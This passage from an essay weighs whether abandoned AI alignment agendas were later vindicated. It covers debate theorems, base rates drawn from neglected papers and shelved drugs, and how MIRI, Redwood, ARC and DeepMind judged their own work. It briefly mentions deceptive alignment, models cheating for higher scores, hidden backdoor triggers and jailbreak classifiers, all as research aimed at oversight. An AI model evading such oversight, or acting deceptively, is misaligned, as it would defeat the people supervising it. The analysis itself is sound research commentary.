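But Bob can do the same to an honest argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can insist that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimate for each subclaim is then 90%, which is only ten points too low, so Alice can catch him only in a small error, even though his estimates together make the conclusion certainly false.

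Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. In the example, ε is 0.1 and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10. An argument from a large body of overlapping evidence can have a much smaller ρ, because a few mistakes don't overturn it.

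#### What was proved and what was assumed

The main theorem has two parts. If the debate has d levels below the original question, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a score of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average score to at most

P/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η (eta) is a small error. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, honesty earns at least 1/256. An Alice who is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus η, so honesty pays if η is small enough. The second part doesn't require a stable argument. If Alice has only unstable ones, she loses even when she is right, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

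Bob needs more computation than Alice, by an amount that grows in proportion to

q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²

where q is the number of subclaims in each round and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits her argument into very few parts. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

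The method also requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim she uses. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) forum announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving explained that Bob must have roughly the same knowledge as Alice, or she could hide things from him. People must also judge the final claims correctly. Irving agreed with a commenter that systematic human bias is a big issue, and said that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

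For a while, the best evidence for debate's recovery was a theorem whose proof was wrong. A footnote in the paper's July 2026 version explains that the original defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a simpler set of rules. Alice again splits her argument into subclaims, but now Bob may show that the argument is too fragile or choose a subclaim to challenge. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 scientific papers support a conclusion, which is true if at least 50 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of her 66 papers don't support it, so a random check catches her 26% of the time. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single bad one would overturn the conclusion, and a random check might have a 2% chance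 of finding it. Bob would then win by pointing out that the argument is fragile.

If each of those papers depended on 99 others, and so on for three levels, the full argument would have about 970,000 parts. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing correctly at each level, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion in each debate, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The new guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and neither debater can do better by being dishonest.

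Li and colleagues also proved that even the best possible rules need about ρ^d human judgements, as theirs do, unless they make further assumptions about how people judge. When an argument depends on every one of its subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the debate saves nothing compared with checking the whole argument.

#### Has debate been vindicated?

Beth Barnes was impressed by the 2025 paper but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought it didn't solve the original examples and found its title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, disagreed and thought most people who knew of the problem should change their minds significantly. They had feared that dishonest debaters would win, he argued, whereas under the new rules the remaining danger is that honest ones lose.

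I think Barnes is right about the original problem. She and Christiano had asked for a way to tell a long, fragile, honest argument from an obfuscated one, and the new rules reject both. Their 2020 post had already allowed that a judge could trust an argument that would be wrong only if it had many flaws. Li and colleagues' rules rely on random checks of such arguments. The newer papers turn that remark into precise theorems with workable strategies. This is real progress, but their results cover the part of debate that Barnes and Christiano had doubted least.

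The value of the result depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave this open. They prove that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but it may be hard to know whether evidence is independent. For example, ten studies that share a flawed dataset are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Experiments haven't yet settled the question either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped them correct mistaken beliefs, but results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges. The human results are encouraging for debate in general, but correcting a mistaken belief is a different task from finding a flaw that both debaters have lost track of.

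Debate has had a revival. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made debate one of its alignment team's agendas, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* explains. Debate will be vindicated if developers use it to supervise a system on questions they can't check themselves, and others confirm that the answers were right.

### Is there a base rate?

Three of the four historical programmes above were at least partly vindicated. This doesn't mean that an abandoned programme has a 75% chance of vindication, because the three were included here for having succeeded. If they were the only successes among 30 similar programmes, the rate would be 10%, and among 3,000 it would be 0.1%. A longer list of famous revivals would have the same problem. Estimating a base rate requires a list of abandoned programmes compiled before their outcomes were known.

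Research on citations comes closer. A "sleeping beauty" is a scientific paper that attracts little notice for years and then becomes influential. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below the line in between:

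B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0. If a paper has no citations until it gets 40 in a single year, its score is 80 if this happens in year 5 and 380 if it happens in year 20.

Ke and colleagues found that papers fall on a continuous scale of delayed recognition, which is not exceptional, and that no natural boundary separates sleeping beauties from the rest, so the share of papers that wake up depends on where one draws the line. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) had earlier estimated the chance of an awakening from the length and depth of the sleep and the number of citations afterwards. The odds are poor for an individual paper. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature in 2015 that he would expect a paper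 with no citations after ten years never to get any.

Citations also measure attention rather than success. Most neglected papers were not part of an abandoned programme, and some are correct. Scientists may cite an old paper again because its subject has become fashionable or because a new instrument has become available. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes physics papers that were neglected for decades until experimental techniques had advanced enough to make them relevant.

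#### An estimate from shelved drugs

Drug companies often stop developing a compound that is safe enough to test in people but doesn't work well enough against its target disease. In 2012, the US National Institutes of Health persuaded eight companies to offer 58 such compounds to outside researchers. The following year it gave $12.7 million to nine projects to test some of them against other diseases. The nine projects form a proper cohort because the agency chose them before anyone knew the results.

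None of the nine had led to an approved medicine by the end of 2023. In one project, for instance, a year-long trial of an abandoned cancer drug in 159 people with Alzheimer's disease found no benefit. If every project had the same chance p of success, the probability that all nine would fail is

(1 − p)⁹

This is 91% if p is 0.01, 39% if p is 0.1, 13% if p is 0.2 and 5% if p is about 0.28. The result is good evidence against a success rate much above 28%, but only weak evidence for 1% over 10%. Someone who initially considered every value of p equally likely would now estimate it at 1/11, or about 9%.

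The figure could still change substantially. New medicines often take more than ten years to develop, and work on at least one of the compounds, for a heart valve disease, was still under way. If it succeeds, the result becomes one in nine and the corresponding upper limit rises from 28% to 43%.

The rate also applies only to compounds that somebody chose to try again. The nine projects used at most nine of the 58 compounds, or 16%. Even at the upper limit of 28%, a compound on the list would have had about a 4% chance of being picked and then succeeding. The compounds nobody picked might have done just as well.

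### Which comparison fits a small agenda?

The shelved drugs had passed early safety tests, and a trial could show whether they worked, but few alignment agendas have an equally clear test. However, trying a theoretical idea again can cost one researcher's salary, and the researcher can change the idea along the way, while a drug's compound is fixed. Neglected papers are cheap and numerous like these agendas, but a single citation is enough to revive a paper.

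Neural networks, mRNA and gene therapy had all produced working demonstrations before people gave up on them. Rosenblatt's machine could learn simple patterns, and mice injected with mRNA made the protein it encoded. Redwood's classifier also worked to a degree, blocking most descriptions of injuries, and Redwood's later work on adversarial training could be compared with these cases too. MIRI published nothing comparable from its 2017 research directions, so they belong with the far larger number of ideas that never produced a working demonstration, which nobody has counted.

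My guess is that fewer than one in ten small agendas are vindicated within 20 years of being abandoned, but the evidence doesn't rule out one in a hundred or one in five. An outsider who uses such a rate as a starting point shouldn't lower it because the group declared failure, since the rate is already based on abandoned research.

It is also a rate of vindication, which is much lower than the share of abandoned ideas that would work. The agenda in the earlier example had a 0.18 chance of being workable after the group's verdict. If there is a 0.25 chance that anyone seriously takes it up again, and a 0.4 chance that they succeed in time if it is workable, its chance of vindication is 0.018, or about 2%. If most abandoned agendas are like this one, nearly a fifth of them could work, but outsiders would see almost none succeed.

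These revivals were slow, which is bad news for anyone with a short deadline. Neural networks took about 20 years to become respectable again and over 40 to dominate the field. The mRNA vaccines came 30 years after the first mouse experiment. The US first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease 18 years after Gelsinger's death. Research on debate produced a new theoretical result after five years, but that is a much earlier stage than a finished medicine.

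### Who brings a programme back?

The people who return to an abandoned idea are often a mixture of old and new.

| Programme | Main retreat | People behind the revival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1960s | Mostly newcomers, with a few who had never stopped | Vindicated |
| Messenger RNA | Early 1990s | Karikó, who had never stopped, a new collaborator, and companies | Vindicated |
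| Gene therapy | 1999–2003 | Wilson's laboratory and many other groups | Vindicated for some diseases |
| Cold fusion | 1989 | A new team with outside funding | Not vindicated |
| AI debate | 2020 (partial) | Irving, one of its inventors, and newcomers | Too early to tell |

Five hand-picked cases can't show which is more common. But in each successful case, at least one person had preserved the knowledge, and someone else supplied what was missing. Karikó knew how to make mRNA, and Weissman knew how the immune system responds to it. In the debate case, the three authors who corrected the stability theorem had not helped invent the method, and two of them later led the work on the simpler rules.

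Newcomers can revive an abandoned programme only if they can find out what the first team tried. Rosenblatt published his designs, and Barnes and Christiano described their problem precisely enough for a complexity theorist to work on it five years later.

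## How well the verdicts have held up

To measure calibration, someone needs many forecasts, a probability for each, and known outcomes. A weather forecaster supplies all three, since everyone soon finds out whether it rained. One common measure is the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

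None of the verdicts comes with a probability, so scoring them requires guessing one, and the guess greatly affects the score. If Soares gave the 2017 directions a 2% chance and they never succeed, his forecast adds 0.0004 to the sum of squared errors. At 20%, it adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. Most of the outcomes are also unknown, because there may still be time to solve alignment.

Five verdicts would be too few to show whether the groups' confidence is justified, even if each came with a probability and an outcome. If the groups were 90% sure of each verdict, the probability that all five hold up would be 0.59 if they are right 90% of the time, and still 0.17 if they are overconfident and right only 70% of the time. The probability that exactly four hold up is similar in the two cases (0.33 and 0.36), so that result would barely help distinguish them.

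In December 2021, Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress on ELK within a year. This is the nearest thing to a forecast that could be scored, but even it has no agreed outcome, because the result depends on how much credit ARC deserves for its new work on explanations.

### Claim by claim

A verdict usually contains several claims, and some can be checked separately. In the table, "untested" means evidence could still settle the claim, while "uncheckable" means outsiders lack the information needed to check it. The marks are current as of late 2026.

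| Verdict | The approach will not succeed in time | The stated cause of failure is right | The next plan is better | The rest of the field will also fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI on its 2017 directions | Untested: no known success, but few people kept trying | Uncheckable: MIRI named three possible causes and kept the work private | Contradicted: its search found no better research plan | Untested: no AI system yet powerful enough to settle it |
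| MIRI on agent foundations | Untested: some of the researchers are still working | Untested: "too slow" depends on when AGI arrives | Untested: no international halt so far | Untested, for the same reason |
| Redwood on its classifier | Supported for the classifier, which missed obvious injuries; no such claim about the method | Untested: nobody repeated the experiment with the mistakes corrected | Contradicted: Redwood soon dropped the simpler tasks | No claim |
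| ARC on its early ELK proposals | Supported for the worst case, by published counterexamples; no claim about ordinary cases | Uncheckable: ARC gave no cause | Contradicted so far for anomaly detection; untested for explanations in general | No claim |
| DeepMind on SAEs | Supported so far: other teams found similar weaknesses | Supported in part: accuracy at rebuilding activations was a poor guide | Untested: too recent | No claim |

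MIRI's claim about the rest of the field is the most important in the table and the hardest to test early. Not everyone who has abandoned an agenda shares MIRI's pessimism. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, discussed several of its abandoned projects with Shlegeris in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), but he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%. His estimate is an opinion, not a test of MIRI's claim, but it shows that someone can lose hope in several agendas without concluding that alignment will probably fail.

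On the podcast, Shlegeris also adds to what Redwood said about its classifier in 2022. He now says the project went "kind of surprisingly badly" and has had little influence. Anthropic later trained similar classifiers, which it called constitutional classifiers, to catch jailbreaks. When Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether Redwood's paper had helped with them, Perez said it had not been very influential.

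Greenblatt thinks Redwood should plausibly have produced some version of Anthropic's classifiers in 2022 or 2023. This makes Redwood's refusal to declare a negative result look wise, since a similar method turned out to be useful. But the classifiers' success doesn't show that better execution would have met Redwood's original target, because Anthropic was trying to stop real attackers, who have nothing like Redwood's rewriting tool.

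Shlegeris also explained that the first announcement was too positive because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff and felt pressure to "project strength and project competence", which he regrets. He was not closely involved in that announcement, but his account is better evidence that concern for reputation played a part than an outsider's guess would be.

### Were the groups better at recognising failure than at choosing what came next?

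The groups seem to have been more reliable about what had failed than about what would work next. In the table, three of their next plans are marked "contradicted", but none of their verdicts on what had failed are.

MIRI is an awkward case because it reported "steady progress" in 2019 on the same project it declared a failure in 2020. It had not chosen a replacement, so its next step was to look for one.

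Redwood Research was still "excited to continue working on adversarial training" in September 2022, but dropped that work within months. By then Redwood had also put much of its effort into interpretability, and Shlegeris now says that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically".

Redwood had chosen interpretability partly because it seemed to suit Shlegeris's talent for inventing mathematical concepts. Greenblatt tried to explain how language models with two to four layers predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. He had picked the question because it mattered a lot to the models' accuracy, rather than because it looked easy. He found many small rules that added to and subtracted from one another, and no simple way to write them down. Meanwhile, Redwood used causal scrubbing to score other researchers' published explanations, and the scores were unimpressive.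 By December 2022, Shlegeris doubted that the work deserved so much effort.

ARC's 2024 preference for mechanistic anomaly detection has also held up poorly. Two years later, Winer listed five ingredients that ARC would need to align a powerful AI system, and anomaly detection was the only one he marked "optional". The plan he described is close to low probability estimation, which ARC was also studying in 2024 but expected less from.

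These cases fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that the groups were good at recognising failure. Most ambitious research fails, so a pessimist is usually right. Suppose that 2 of 20 agendas would succeed, and a group randomly labels ten of them hopeless and ten promising. On average, it will be right about nine of the agendas it calls hopeless and one of those it calls promising. To show skill, a group would have to abandon agendas that do worse than the ones it keeps, and nobody has enough cases to check whether any group does.

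The groups were also slower to recognise failure than their final verdicts suggest. Shlegeris says that Redwood decided in late 2021 that the classifier project had gone "pretty well", and expanded into interpretability because of this. He now thinks that judgement was premature. MIRI also thought its work was progressing steadily a year before giving it up. If these earlier judgements count, the groups were wrong about failure at first and right later, after more evidence came in.

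### Plans as options

A researcher could object that calling a research plan promising means that it is worth trying, not that it will succeed, and that a group can always stop if the plan goes badly.

Suppose that a first look at an idea costs 1 and has a 0.1 chance of showing that the idea works. Finishing the work would then cost 5 and be worth 100. The expected gain is

0.1 × (100 − 5) − 1 = 8.5

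A group that had to pay for everything in advance would expect to gain only 0.1 × 100 − 6 = 4. The plan is worth trying in both cases, even though it fails nine times out of ten, but being able to stop early more than doubles its value.

Winer wrote that anomaly detection, if it worked, would cure both deceptive alignment and models' tendency to cheat for higher scores. This is a good defence of the research, since even a small chance of that could justify some of it. Its failure so far doesn't show that ARC was wrong to look into it.

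The defence works less well for forecasts. In 2019 Soares wrote that he expected more exciting results "reasonably soon", a vague forecast that turned out wrong. Calling one approach the most promising also ranks it above the others, and later results can show that the ranking was poor.

If plans are options, the time and effort they take matter more than whether they succeed. Redwood's whole technical team worked on its classifier for about six months, with roughly six people at first and then four until the end. Shlegeris wishes Redwood had assumed that its first paper of this kind would go badly and had started with a one-month project. It could then have learned most of the same lessons about running a project with a fraction of the effort.

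### What the people and money did next

Stopping can be the right decision even if the abandoned approach would eventually have worked, provided the researchers did something better with their time.

MIRI argued in 2020 that when work is going slowly enough, it is better to give up and move to projects that have "a real chance" of making the first AGI systems alignable. The argument depends on such projects existing, and MIRI knew of none. Its leaders searched for the next few years without finding one, so before 2024 its researchers seem to have gained little from the change. That doesn't make the decision a bad one, because MIRI couldn't have known in 2020 that its search would fail, and the staff who thought the old work could be rescued were free to try. The later move to policy is harder to credit to the 2020 verdict, because it came after ChatGPT had made politicians much more willing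 to listen.

Redwood moved much of its effort from a project that disappointed it to one it now regrets. The benefit came later and was mostly a change of habits. By 2023, its researchers had learned to try the simplest method first and to ask whether a more complicated one was any better. In one project, on detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, they started with sophisticated methods and took longer than they would have liked to find that simple ones did better. Shlegeris and Greenblatt wish they had spent those years thinking harder about how AI development was likely to go and what safety work it would require.

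ARC's change of emphasis has produced the most results. Its work on estimating the outputs of random networks has led to a theorem, a method that beats sampling on some networks, and a public contest. Winer says this research is also easy to divide up, so ARC can ask one academic to extend it to the type of network used in language models and another to apply it to a problem from physics. Anomaly detection never had such clear questions for outsiders to work on. But estimating the outputs of random networks is an easier problem, which makes progress easier to see.

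### The missing comparison

The benefit of stopping is the value of what a group did next minus the value of what it would have achieved by continuing. These comparisons cover only the first amount, because nobody can observe the second.

A negative verdict can also discourage the research that might prove it wrong. If MIRI's statement persuades other researchers to avoid its 2017 directions, those directions will produce nothing, whether or not they are hopeless. The table therefore marks MIRI's claim "untested" even though nearly six years have passed without a known success.

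Sometimes another group's work roughly indicates what would have happened if the original group had continued. Anthropic's classifiers give some idea of what Redwood might have achieved, and the work of former members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team may do the same for that agenda. But Anthropic had different goals and could use much better models to generate attacks, while the former MIRI researchers may have less money and support than if they had stayed. We therefore can't infer from their results exactly what the original groups would have achieved.

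The problem applies to every major choice a group has made. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, a reader wondered what would have happened if MIRI had never sold the Singularity Summit, an annual event on the future of AI. The reader thought it might have grown into a powerful platform for advocacy, which is now MIRI's priority, but it might also have faded away.

Better records would make the verdicts a little easier to judge. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* suggested that, for even its most sensitive projects, MIRI could give the number of hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still active. This would show how thoroughly MIRI had tested each project before dropping it, without revealing dangerous ideas. A funder could also pay for small continuations of abandoned agendas chosen by lottery. Enough of these continuations would show how often groups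 give up on something that works, but the results would take years.

### Too early or too late?

Most published opinions about the timing of these decisions are forum comments, and they disagree.

Redwood's former adviser thought the group should have stopped its simpler adversarial training tasks sooner. He suggested that if it had recognised earlier that its approaches weren't working, it might have found better ones or "just pivoted to interpretability faster". Redwood's leaders now think they should have skipped interpretability, so stopping earlier might only have led them to make that mistake sooner.

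The outside critics of 2023 complained that Redwood had made at least two needlessly disruptive changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. They thought Redwood could have avoided these changes by consulting more senior researchers before it expanded. But they commended its willingness to change course, having seen many other groups, especially in universities, settle permanently on a mediocre agenda.

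At least one outsider approved of Redwood's decision to stop interpretability research. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that nearly anything people hope to do with interpretability is probably easier without it, and its author suspected that Redwood had stopped for this reason. The guess was largely right. Greenblatt recalls that when Redwood considered a specific use for interpretability, it very often found an easier way to do the same thing.

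People disagree about how much MIRI's verdict covers. One forum user thought its leaders' experience should carry weight, especially since MIRI had enough money to continue its research and still judged it not worth funding. Another agreed that the work MIRI had been paying for probably wouldn't yield much, but objected to writing off agent foundations as a whole. This user was hopeful about newer theories that MIRI's leaders had mostly not considered, such as singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. On this view, MIRI would be wrong to discourage other people's work, even though it was right to stop its own.

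MIRI's campaign for a halt to AI development is still the best reason to think it stopped its research agenda too early, but that reason is weaker if a halt is as unlikely as MIRI believes.

People who know ARC well disagree about whether it should stop now. Matolcsi left because he thought the plan would fail, while Christiano returned to lead it and believes that safety researchers undervalue this kind of work. Shlegeris remembers a "glorious, optimistic time" around the start of 2022 when Redwood thought that ARC might make enough theoretical progress within a few months to offer a good solution to alignment. Greenblatt was then working on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, which also didn't succeed. Four years without a solution should lower confidence in ARC's original timetable, but ARC has since changed its methods and has spent much less time on the newer ones.

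Greenblatt worries that Redwood has since overcorrected. It now favours work that looks fairly easy and might not otherwise get done, and he wonders whether it attempts too few projects that would be extremely valuable if they succeeded. He thinks the field has the same problem, with many modest projects, a few long-running ambitious ones, and too few new ambitious ones. For example, he would like to see a way to decode the reasoning of future models if it takes the form of long lists of numbers instead of words. If he is right, Redwood may have been correct to abandon both adversarial training and interpretability but still have drawn too cautious a lesson from them.
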